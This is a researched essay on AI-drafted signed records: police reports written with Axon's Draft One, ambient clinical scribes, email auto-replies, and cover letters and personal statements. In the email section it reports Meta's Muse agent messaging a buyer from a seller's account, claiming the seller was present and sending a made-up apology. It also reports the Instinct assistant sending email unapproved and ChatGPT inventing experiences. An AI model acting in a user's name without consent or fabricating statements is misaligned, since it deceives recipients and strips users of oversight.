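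GPT-4o acknowledged beliefs stated in the first person 98.2% of the time when they were true but only 64.4% when they were false, according to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the statement instead of acknowledging the belief. They did much better when the belief belonged to someone else, such as "Mary". The newer models acknowledged 95% of false beliefs in the third person but 62.6% in the first person, which is the form a signer uses.

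Someone who says "I believe that" and immediately asks "Do I believe that?" may seem to be asking whether they are right. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested this explanation for models' wrong answers by reminding ten open-weight models to answer the question about the user's belief, not to check facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

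| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |

Most of the models could evidently do the task once they had the reminder. Without it, newer models were not reliably better (the Qwen 3.5 models date from 2026 and the Llama models from 2024). Asking for a fact-check lowered average accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 37.2% across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", whereas the reminder raised it to 80.7%. A signer who tells an assistant to "check this for mistakes" may therefore make it more likely to overwrite a belief.

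The wording of the belief mattered too. The models did better on true statements than on false ones by an average of 28 percentage points for "I believe" and 50 for "I vaguely remember", a phrase that honest witnesses have good reason to use. With "I seriously doubt", they did better on false statements.

Neither study asked a model to write a draft, so a model that answers the question wrongly might still record the belief correctly in a letter. The false statements also contradicted general knowledge, such as which pope called the First Crusade. A model has no such knowledge of Maria's accident, so it has little basis for correcting her about the colour of the van unless she also gives it a photograph or someone else's statement. The risk is greatest when the signer's belief conflicts with a document in the conversation or with something widely known.

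Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models, which do well on simpler questions about other people. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), frontier models made no errors when asked what one character thought another believed about the colour of an object. They do worse on longer conversations. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a new run of FANToM, a test in which people join and leave a conversation and the model must work out who knows what. GPT-5.5 answered every question about a conversation correctly in 67.4% of cases, compared with 87.5% for people in the original study and 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023.

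In one of the benchmark's conversations, before Nathaniel arrives, Josue talks about volunteering in a village in Ecuador. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story. Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable, so the true gap between models and people may be smaller than measured, but this mistake is clear. If Nathaniel asked for a statement about that conversation, the same mistake would make him vouch for a story he hadn't heard.

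## Police reports and clinical notes drafted by AI

Police officers and doctors now sign records that software drafts from recordings of their work. The software transcribes what people say at the scene or in the consulting room and rewrites it as the professional's own record. The recording is much fuller than the few sentences Maria typed for the assistant, but it captures only speech and other sounds. A police report also has to cover what the officer saw and why the officer acted, and a clinical note has to cover what the doctor felt when pressing on a wrist.

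### How Draft One writes a police report

The American company Axon launched Draft One in 2024 for use with its body cameras. Axon advertises that it halves the time reports take, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). A small but growing number of Michigan police departments use AI to help write reports, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

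Suppose an officer wearing one of these cameras comes to Maria's accident and talks to her, Tom and the van driver. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how the report is then drafted. Software transcribes the audio, and the officer enters the type of incident, how serious it was and whether it led to an arrest. Draft One sends these details, the transcript and Axon's instructions to a language model from OpenAI. The model returns a narrative in a standard order: background, the officer's actions, the suspect's reactions, and the grounds for suspicion.

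The model doesn't receive the video, so a dent in the van's bumper won't reach the draft unless someone mentions it. Lauer reports that vendors don't consider programs that interpret images effective enough for this work. Draft One leaves blanks in square brackets where the officer may want to add something. The officer fills them in or deletes them, corrects the rest, and signs an acknowledgement that the report came from Draft One and now matches the officer's recollection. The officer then copies the text into the department's records system. In Aurora, Colorado, officers typically paste it into a Word document first and revise it there, according to Westword. Axon describes optional safeguards, such as deliberate errors for the officer to find and a minimum amount of text the officer must write.

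Leaving a blank is better than guessing, but the software does so only where the transcript seems to lack information. If Tom tells the officer that the van jumped the light, the model may write "The van ran the red light" without a blank, because the transcript appears to supply the fact. Errors can also come from the speech program, in addition to any confusion about who is speaking. The civil liberties group ACLU (2024) warns that the program may mishear or make up words when the audio is unclear.

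In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the draft report described an officer turning into a frog. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) relays the story, which a sergeant told to show why it is important to correct drafts. Any officer would notice that error, but an officer might miss a threat that the draft had picked up from a character in a crime drama.

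### Drafts that nobody keeps

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that the original draft disappears when the officer closes the window. The logs show that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the model wrote or what the officer changed. An Axon product manager said the company chose not to store drafts because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

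In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defends Draft One by saying that it mirrors the way police have long written reports, since departments have always kept only the final version and the officer remains responsible for it. But an officer who deletes a sentence from their own draft is usually rewording something they know, while a sentence written by Draft One may state something the officer never knew.

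EFF's example is a report stating that "the subject made a threatening gesture". If that sentence was in the first draft, the model must have inferred the gesture from the dialogue, because it had no video. If it appeared only in the final report, the officer added it, presumably from memory. A court would want to know which happened, but without the draft it can only ask the officer, and an officer accused of lying could blame the software.

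The missing records make it hard even to count AI reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a few months by searching for the disclosure it puts in each one. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such disclosure and told EFF that they couldn't produce a list. Fan (2025), in *AI-Generated Police Reports*, mentions a department that struggled to identify AI reports because officers had mixed generated passages with their own. Axon admitted to one department that, on at least three occasions, a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

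The prosecuting attorney's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any narrative that police produced with AI's help. In a memo that EFF quotes, the office said it hoped the reports would become reliable in the near future. The refusal protects defendants only if officers comply, because prosecutors would have trouble recognising a Draft One report that an officer didn't declare.

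### Disclosure in Utah, kept drafts in California

Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer on any police report that generative AI wrote fully or in part. The officer must also certify that they have checked the report for accuracy. The law doesn't require anyone to keep the draft.

California went further with SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls it the first such state law, but Utah's came earlier, and the law professor Ferguson correctly counts California second in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) explains that every page of an AI-assisted report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote the report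 fully or in part. The officer must sign the final version, and the department must keep the first draft for as long as the final report. According to a California State Senate press release, departments must also record who created the report and which footage it relied on.

The saved first draft is more useful than the label, which shows the van driver's lawyer that AI wrote some of the report but not which sentences. With the first draft and the footage, the lawyer can trace "The van ran the red light" back to Tom and see whether the officer corrected it. EFF supported the bill partly for this reason and pointed out, while it was pending, that Draft One as then designed could not comply.

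The definition of a first draft may have a gap. A California Legislature analysis defines it as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by AI". If an officer dislikes that version and asks for another, the department apparently has to keep only the rejected version. Another California Legislature analysis describes a later amendment, which provides that a draft is not the officer's official statement. That seems fair, because the officer hasn't adopted it. If lawyers could treat every correction as a contradiction, officers would have a reason to make fewer corrections.

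### The recording's version and the officer's

Neither law requires officers to write down what they remember before they read the draft. An officer who reads the draft first may absorb its version of events, as people do in experiments on the misinformation effect, and then certify in good faith that the report matches their recollection. The report can influence the officer again when they testify. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that officers who testify months or years after an incident typically rely on their reports for the details.

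The recording is more reliable for the exact words people used, which officers often misremember. But a use-of-force report has to reflect what the officer perceived, and a microphone can pick up things the officer missed. Suppose a bystander shouts "He's got a knife!" during a struggle and the officer doesn't hear it. The draft includes the shout, and the officer reads it afterwards. The finished report may then give the impression that the officer acted on a warning, even though every word in it could be accurate and the footage would seem to support it.

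A draft can also leave out something the officer knows. If the officer at Maria's accident noticed a lit phone on the van's passenger seat but said nothing about it, the draft won't mention it. The officer would have to remember to add it to a narrative that already looks complete.

In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) worries that the software will fill gaps in both facts and law. Draft One's standard narrative includes the grounds for suspicion, but an officer may never have said aloud the real reason for stopping someone. In minor cases, which get little investigation, prosecutors often decide on charges and plea bargains largely from the police report, so a plausible reason supplied by the software might never be challenged.

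Police in Manchester, New Hampshire, learned to describe their actions and observations aloud while the camera was running, because earlier testing had shown that this improved the drafts. Narrating also puts the officer's perceptions on record before any draft can alter them. But it is hard to do in a fight, and an officer who knows that the recording will become the report may start to tailor what they say to it. The ACLU considers the contamination of memory a problem that can't be solved even in theory, which is too strong, since an officer could dictate a short account before opening the draft.

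### ChatGPT and the Chicago use-of-force reports

The immigration agent who had ChatGPT write a use-of-force report gave it far less information than Draft One gets. Ellis (2025), in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, mentions this in a footnote to an opinion of more than 200 pages on how federal agents treated protesters and journalists in the Chicago area. The cited footage lasts 42 seconds. Ellis identified one instance and did not determine how many other reports agents had written with ChatGPT's help.

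Ellis did compare other reports with the footage. One agent wrote that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", but she found that the video showed them just standing there when agents first used force. In another incident, agents reported that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them, but the video showed agents taking a protester's bike and throwing it aside. She didn't attribute either discrepancy to ChatGPT, and people can write inaccurate reports without AI. In the same case, a Border Patrol commander conceded in a deposition that nobody had thrown a rock at him before he first used tear gas, contrary to his earlier testimony.

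Her findings no longer stand as precedent. After the operation wound down, the plaintiffs asked to end the case, and on 5 March 2026 the appeal court vacated the injunction and the factual findings. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, the court wanted to discourage similarly broad injunctions and stop future litigants from using findings that no court could now review. The decision was not based on the use of ChatGPT, and the footage of the agent's request still exists.

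### Measuring time and accuracy

Axon's publicity included a claim from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One cut their report-writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* explains that the figure came from officers' own estimates. Adams and colleagues tested the claim with a randomised trial in Manchester. They assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening the template to submitting the report.

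In the main analysis, reports by the Draft One group took about 30 minutes less, but the margin of error was roughly 78 minutes either way because a few reports took extremely long. When the researchers dropped the longest 5%, the Draft One group took about 3 minutes more, give or take 7. The other group's reports averaged 47 minutes with the same cut, so the result rules out a time saving close to half. The most likely explanation is that the narrative is only part of the job. Officers also enter data on every person and piece of property, and many already use templates for common incidents.

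Police in Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using Draft One after a three-month trial. According to EFF, their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts cut into the time officers saved. Such a tool saves the most time for officers who don't check its work. People can also misjudge whether they have saved time. In a survey after a randomised trial at one US department, 48% of officers who had used an AI report tool said that it had saved them time, though they rated its effect on speed no higher than officers who hadn't used it did.

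The best comparison of quality comes from a later study by Adams and other researchers, who asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One, without saying which were which. The supervisors could not tell the AI reports from the others, and they approved about 22% of each kind. But they rated the AI reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They also rated them as less complete, as one would expect of drafts based only on audio.

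The accuracy result is only suggestive. Its p-value was 0.038, and when raters score several qualities, at least one p-value will fairly often fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The ratings also measured how accurate a report seemed, not how well it matched the footage. The finding about approval is more worrying for anyone who relies on supervisors as a safeguard, because the supervisors noticed a weakness and approved the reports anyway.

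Officers in Lafayette tested Form One, an Axon product that does a different job from Draft One: it fills in fields such as names and addresses. According to Techdirt, quoting Forbes, it got names and number plates wrong even when they were stated clearly in the footage, and one officer said that a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access. Techdirt argues that if Form One can't copy a name, Draft One can hardly be trusted with a whole encounter. That doesn't quite follow, because a program can get a plate number wrong and still summarise a conversation well. However, a wrong plate in a narrative can also send police to the wrong person.

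An English pilot came closer to Maria's situation. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) assessed a tool that Hertfordshire police used to turn video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the AI statements were harder to read than officers' own and that some contained hallucinations. Adams told ACLU that the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. This was only the first version, but it was built to produce ordinary statements, whereas the officer in *R v Gibson* asked Copilot for a tearful one.

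### Ambient scribes in medicine

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation, usually through a phone or computer, and drafts the clinical note. It works much like Draft One, except that the language model sorts the content into the patient's history, the examination, the doctor's assessment and the plan. The doctor edits the note and signs it.

Suppose the cyclist from Maria's accident sees a doctor about a sore wrist. The cyclist describes the fall aloud, so the AI scribe can write the history from what it hears. But the doctor may examine the wrist in silence. The note would normally include a finding from the exam, and if the scribe writes "no tenderness", it has made that finding up. Doctors can prevent this by saying their findings aloud, much as the Manchester officers learned to do.

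In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation*, Aaron Tierney and colleagues (2024) described errors by an AI scribe introduced at a large Californian medical group. A doctor talked about scheduling a prostate examination, and the scribe recorded that it had taken place. In another consultation, a patient had problems with their hands, feet and mouth, and the note gave a diagnosis of hand, foot and mouth disease.

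In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors occur. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes that a model had written from transcripts. They found that 1.47% of the sentences contained something the transcript didn't support, and that the notes left out relevant information from 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. The clinicians classed 44% of the unsupported statements as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with about 17% of the omissions. At those rates, about one in five 30-sentence notes would contain a major unsupported statement.

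The rates are averages over 18 model set-ups, and the better ones made fewer errors. The team included staff of Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe. The model started from written transcripts, so the test did not measure speech-recognition errors. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's speech-recognition program Whisper made up whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the audio clips they tested.

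Asgari's study has no separate category for words attributed to the wrong person, so it gives no rate for these errors. They could easily be serious. If the cyclist's partner mentions being allergic to ibuprofen during the visit, the allergy may end up in the cyclist's record.

### What doctors gain, and what they correct

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues report a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. One group used the scribe Nabla, another used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and a third worked as usual. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the third group, but did not change significantly with DAX. The doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which probably diluted the effect. They reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions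 and wrong pronouns.

Other benefits also look modest. Adams cites a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues in which scribes saved doctors about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments but did not reduce their after-hours work. The doctors had chosen to take part. Kristine Olson and colleagues (2025) reported a more striking result in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, where the proportion of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, among 263 clinicians at six US health systems.

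Olson's study had no control group. Some clinicians may have signed up during an unusually bad month and would have felt better anyway, and others may have answered hopefully because they liked having a new tool. The result is still worth taking seriously, because doctors who can look at the patient instead of the keyboard may benefit in ways that can't be measured in minutes. But the Fort Collins estimate of 82% also came from enthusiastic users without a comparison group, and a trial did not confirm it.

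These studies don't show how many of the scribes' errors doctors corrected. Asgari's clinicians checked notes that no doctor had edited, and the Los Angeles doctors could report only errors they had noticed. The nearest evidence is a simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained planted errors, and between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. A doctor who was in the room with the patient should catch more errors, but perhaps not when signing 20 notes at the end of the day.

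### Checking the record against the recording

Police footage allows a much more thorough check of a report than a consultation's audio allows of a clinical note. A lawyer can check a claimed gesture against the video, even though Draft One never used it. But the camera may have faced the wrong way, and it can't show what the officer noticed or feared. Audio of a consultation can confirm that the cyclist reported wrist pain, but not that the doctor pressed the wrist or felt no swelling, unless someone said so.

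The two professions also lose different parts of the evidence. Police departments generally keep the footage, while Draft One discards the draft. In medicine, the audio may be lost. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Nabla erased its recordings for data safety reasons, so nobody could compare the transcript with what people had said.

Medicine has another check, because patients can often read their own notes and know whether the doctor examined them. Like the doctor, they usually want an accurate record. The van driver can read the police report too, but an investigator may discount any correction from someone with so much to lose.

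A recording can prove that a particular error occurred, such as the prostate examination that never happened. But officers and doctors also make mistakes when they write unaided, so without a control group, recordings can't show whether AI makes records worse overall. Researchers would have to check both AI-drafted and unaided records of similar encounters against the same kind of recording. The police supervisors in the blind study rated the reports without checking them against recordings.

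## Emails, job applications and personal statements

Readers can rarely check an email or application against a recording. If Maria tells a colleague that she has read a report, or tells a recruiter that she once ran a team, the reader usually has only her word for it.

### Replies that answer for the user

Suppose Maria's manager writes, "Have you read the report? Can you join us on Thursday to discuss it?" Her email program offers to draft a reply, and she accepts. The draft reads, "Thanks for sending this. I have read the report and am happy to attend on Thursday." Maria has not told the program whether she has read the report or can attend. The program had the manager's questions and many examples of how people answer such questions.

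If she sends the reply, "happy to attend" commits her to Thursday, even if she has a dentist's appointment that day. Nobody will care whether she is happy. She can still make the promise good by turning up, but sending the email can't make "I have read the report" true. (She could read it before Thursday, as people who have written this sentence themselves often do.)

The tendency towards agreement is older than chatbots. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's early system for suggesting three short answers to an email. The system favoured positive answers so strongly that the engineers added a rule to include a negative one. A prototype also suggested "I love you" in reply to many kinds of messages, because people write it often and it was a safe guess when the system was unsure. Current assistants read the whole conversation and write far better replies,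 but the conversation still doesn't show whether, for example, the user opened an attachment.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) reports randomised experiments in which pairs of people chatted with reply suggestions available. The suggestions made the conversations faster and more positive, and people rated partners who used them as more cooperative. But people gave worse ratings to partners they suspected of using the suggestions.

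Coman and Cardon (2025) found a similar penalty when they asked about 1,100 professionals to judge a congratulatory email from a manager. When the manager had used little AI help, 83% considered the manager sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when the help was extensive. The participants were told how much help the manager had used, which recipients of real emails seldom know. Both results give senders a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

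### Messages the user never saw

Maria could at least have read her reply before sending it, but an AI agent can send messages without showing them to anyone. In September 2026, Meta released Muse, an agent that Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes as able to work on a person's behalf across the apps they use every day.

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of what followed. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer and gave him Robb's address. The buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and the family left after 20 minutes. An hour later the buyer received an apology saying that Robb had "got tied up and missed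 you completely".

Robb knew nothing about this, and the buyer thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. Each message was something a seller might plausibly write next, but two of them were made up. The apology was the worse one because it gave a false explanation for the harm the first invention had done.

*AI Agents' Access to Personal Information Raises Privacy Concerns* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Meta told Robb that Muse had shared the address because of permissions he granted when he connected his Marketplace profile. Robb said that he had entered it as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. Whoever is right about the address, Muse could not have learned from a permission setting whether Robb was at home. The buyer and the seller both described the exchange, so it very likely happened, but we can't tell from one keyboard sale how often agents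 do this.

It was also a Marketplace message rather than an email. The email incident that drew most attention in 2026 was milder. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes how an assistant called Instinct sent an email for the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton without consulting her. She called its contents innocuous, so the problem was that the assistant sent it at all. Vogel argues that permission to read someone's inbox should not automatically include permission to write from it.

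Worse emails may exist that nobody has noticed. Vogel cites a public list of 59 incidents involving AI agents, half of which took at least 70 days to discover. The list covers many kinds of failure, but a polite false email would be especially hard to detect because the recipient has no reason to question it and the person named at the bottom doesn't know it exists.

Muse pauses for the user's approval before it sends an email or spends money, according to PPC Land. The user can then adopt the message or reject it, but people can get into the habit of saying yes. Techlicious reports that users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission, and that Anthropic calls the resulting inattention "approval fatigue". Many of those requests presumably deserved approval, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness.

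### What a cover letter used to prove

Job applicants often write "I have read your advertisement with interest". Before AI, a letter that addressed the details of the job was strong evidence that the applicant had read the advertisement, because it was hard to write one otherwise. An AI tool can now write such a letter from the advertisement, even if the applicant hasn't read it.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured what this did to the value of applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. A language model scored about 1.6 million of the applications on a scale of 0 to 18, mainly on how well they fitted the job. One criterion was whether the text showed that the worker had read the details of the post.

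Before ChatGPT, an application that scored one standard deviation above average improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. From March 2024, the same advantage was worth about $15. Workers with higher scores had once tended to spend longer on their applications and had been more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers had good reason to care less about high scores once those scores no longer predicted good work. Applications written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for applications before ChatGPT. Workers who spent longer on applications written with the tool tended to score lower.

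The study is best known for estimating that the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Those figures come from a simulation in which employers learn nothing from written applications. In the real market, employers still gave good applications some credit.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the platform's AI tool, introduced in April 2023, using over five million applications for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a web programming language. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and by 36% even for letters written without the tool. Some of those writers may have used ChatGPT instead, but others must have written their own letters and still received less credit for tailoring them. Employers gave more weight to workers' past ratings, which favours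 people who already have ratings. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall hiring rate.

Most users of the tool sent its letters with little or no editing. Neither study checked whether the letters were true, and a letter can fit a job closely without inventing anything. Employers lost evidence of effort and interest. A related experiment described by Columbia Business School found that AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4% to 9%.

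### The rules for university applicants

UCAS, which handles undergraduate applications in the UK, requires applicants to declare that their personal statement hasn't been copied or provided from another source, including AI software. According to UCAS's *A guide to using AI and ChatGPT with your personal statement*, submitting a statement that AI wrote in whole or large part "could be considered cheating". UCAS staff look for fraud and for similarities between statements, and may notify universities of what they find. Applicants may use AI to brainstorm, plan a structure and check readability.

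The guide is less clear about drafting from notes. It mentions, apparently with approval, that Microsoft Copilot can turn a few bullet points into a first draft of a paragraph. A cautious applicant who supplied the facts but let Copilot write the sentences might wonder whether they could truthfully make the declaration.

Applicants to many US colleges use a shared form, the Common App, and certify that everything they submit is "my own work, factually true, and honestly presented" (quoted in Thacker, 2026, *Every College Uses the Common App. Most Ignore Its AI Rules*). A clause in the separate fraud policy, which Notre Dame reproduces, forbids applicants to pass off as their own either another person's "thoughts, language, ideas, expressions, or experiences" or "the substantive content or output" of an AI program.

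"Substantive" is open to interpretation, and colleges have set different limits. College Transitions' *Will College Admissions Officers Check My Application Essays for AI?* quotes Brown University's rule, which allows AI only for spelling and grammar. Education Week (2024) reported that Caltech also accepted brainstorming, and that Georgia Tech told applicants to use AI the way they would collaborate with people. Thacker, whose company sells essay reviews, found that only 32 of 174 universities mentioned the Common App's AI rule.

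For invented experiences, the words "factually true" matter more than any of this. They apply no matter who wrote the essay, so they also rule out a charity project that a student made up without help.

### What applicants do with AI

In a 2024 survey by foundry10, an education research organisation, about a third of US students who had applied to college that year said they had used AI for their essays. Roughly half of those used it only for tasks such as brainstorming and checking grammar. About 6% of all applicants had AI write the final draft. People may not admit to something that could lose them a place, and the survey is two years old, so these figures are probably too low for 2026. Still, they suggest that many students stayed within roughly the limits UCAS sets.

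An essay can misrepresent its writer even if every sentence in it is true. Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, asked 200 people to introduce themselves with an assistant that favoured one of three topics: their interests, their work or hospitality. The favoured topic affected what people chose to write about. The experiment was small and used an older model, but the effect fits the later finding that suggestions influence the topics of opinion pieces. An applicant who would have written about caring for a grandfather may end up writing about a debating club because the assistant suggested it first.

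When given little information, models also write about the same sort of person. *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2025) compared essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective US university with essays that models wrote for the same questions. The models' essays differed recognisably from the students', and adding details such as an applicant's sex, race and home area to the request hardly made them more similar. A student who supplied a page of notes would presumably get a more individual essay.

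### The case for leniency

People have long had help with these texts. Parents correct them, teachers suggest examples, careers offices hand out templates, and some families pay for help. UniAdmissions' *AI Writing & UCAS Personal Statements 2026* advises applicants to get human help instead of relying on AI, and offers one-to-one support from "an expert Oxbridge tutor". The Common App's rules treat a tutor's language and a chatbot's alike, but a similarity check is unlikely to find a tutor's sentences because they don't resemble those of thousands of other applicants.

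A strict rule against AI would therefore most disadvantage applicants who can't afford a tutor, much as it would witnesses who can't afford a solicitor. On Freelancer.com, the workers who had tailored their letters least gained most from the AI tool.

Readers also know the conventions, so a recruiter learns nothing about anyone's delight from "I am delighted to apply for this position". Some evidence suggests that recruiters read letters this way. In the two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved applicants' cover letters but didn't get them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standardised sections that carried less weight.

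This argument is strong when applied to wording, but even there it has a limit. Congratulations are about as conventional as emails get, yet the professionals in Coman and Cardon's survey still cared whether the manager had written them. A reader can ignore "delighted" in a cover letter but value "I'm proud of what you did" from a boss.

The argument fails for claims of experience. In UCAS's example of good writing, an applicant to study law describes "shadowing a solicitor" and attending the local magistrates' court. If AI had added the placement for a student who never did one, an admissions tutor could not discount it as convention, because other applicants write such sentences about placements they really did. A recruiter who learned that an applicant was merely resigned to applying would not mind, but an admissions tutor who learned that the placement was invented might withdraw the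 offer, and by then another student might have lost the place. A human tutor who made up the placement would have done the same wrong, so comparing AI with human helpers doesn't excuse it.

UCAS's advice could make such inventions more likely. Its ChatGPT-generated examples of bad writing include "From a young age, I have been fascinated" and a vague reference to extracurricular activities. UCAS criticises them as bland and impersonal, and tells applicants to give specific examples. If a student pastes that criticism into ChatGPT and asks for a more personal version without describing any placement, it may invent one. In Advancing Access' *My experience of using Chat GPT to write a UCAS Personal Statement*, an adviser found that ChatGPT produced "a whole statement full of lies" when simply asked for a statement.

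## Drafting procedures and training that keep to the signer's knowledge

The adviser who got a statement full of false claims from ChatGPT had told it nothing about the applicant. A ghostwriter would have started by asking questions, and an assistant could do the same. It would judge what is at stake, take the signer's account, record each claim, draft from that record, mark the gaps, have the signer confirm the claims, and keep the original. Police have used some of these steps for years, while others are only proposals.

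### Taking the account first

Maria's statement is for the police, so strangers will rely on it for facts that only she can supply, and the van driver could suffer if it is wrong. A reply about lunch doesn't need such care. Courts and employers already have different rules for different documents, but having the assistant judge the stakes is only a proposal. The request "Write up what happened at the bus stop" could be for an account to send to a friend or an insurer, so it is worth asking who will read it.

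The assistant then takes Maria's account before it offers any wording. The best-tested model for this step is the cognitive interview, which police use widely, according to *The effect of response modality on witness statements*. In the original version, the interviewer asks the witness to mentally return to the scene, report everything, and go through the events in a different order and from another perspective.

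*The cognitive interview* (1999) combined 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees. Cognitive interviews produced many more correct details than standard interviews (a difference of 0.87 standard deviations) and slightly more incorrect ones (0.28). Accuracy was similar, with 85% of details correct compared with 82% in standard interviews. A drafter who uses the method therefore gets a fuller account, but about one detail in seven is still wrong, and a faithful draft will repeat those errors.

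Open questions should come before specific ones. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer*, the details witnesses volunteered were 93% accurate. Accuracy over the whole interview was 87% for people without a stammer and 89% for people with one, which implies roughly 80% for answers to specific prompts. The lower figure may only mean that the prompts covered details people remembered less well. Even so, the assistant should record which of Maria's details she volunteered and which came from a question.

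An early account may also help her remember. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) tested this with 90 mock witnesses. Ten minutes after the event, some answered brief questions from a chatbot, some answered a person, and the rest gave no account. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, compared with 52.5 for those questioned by a person and 38.2 for those who gave no early account.

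Research on the Self-Administered Interview, a written form that witnesses complete alone, mostly agrees. Horry, Hughes and colleagues (*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview*, 2020) found that people who had filled it in gave fuller and more accurate accounts later, although their first accounts were slightly less accurate than those from other formats. Police in Norway, Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands have adopted it. But in two later experiments by Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson (*The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*), the form helped immediate recall but did not produce more correct information after a delay. Witnesses in the meta-analysis also completed the form within an hour of the event, whereas Maria might not open an assistant until the next day.

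AI can ask reasonable questions, at least under supervision. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, 78 children aged six to eight watched a video and then answered questions from either a human interviewer or ChatGPT, whose questions a researcher relayed. ChatGPT obtained about as much correct information as the human interviewers did and less false information, apparently because it asked fewer questions. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) instructed its AI interviewer to stay neutral and not to steer people with follow-up questions.

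Models don't always follow such instructions. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a model told to ask one question at a time asked multi-part questions in 28.7% of the turns that contained a question. If an assistant asks Maria "Did you see the van, and was it going fast?", her "yes" could answer either part. A fixed set of opening questions would be safer than having the model write its own.

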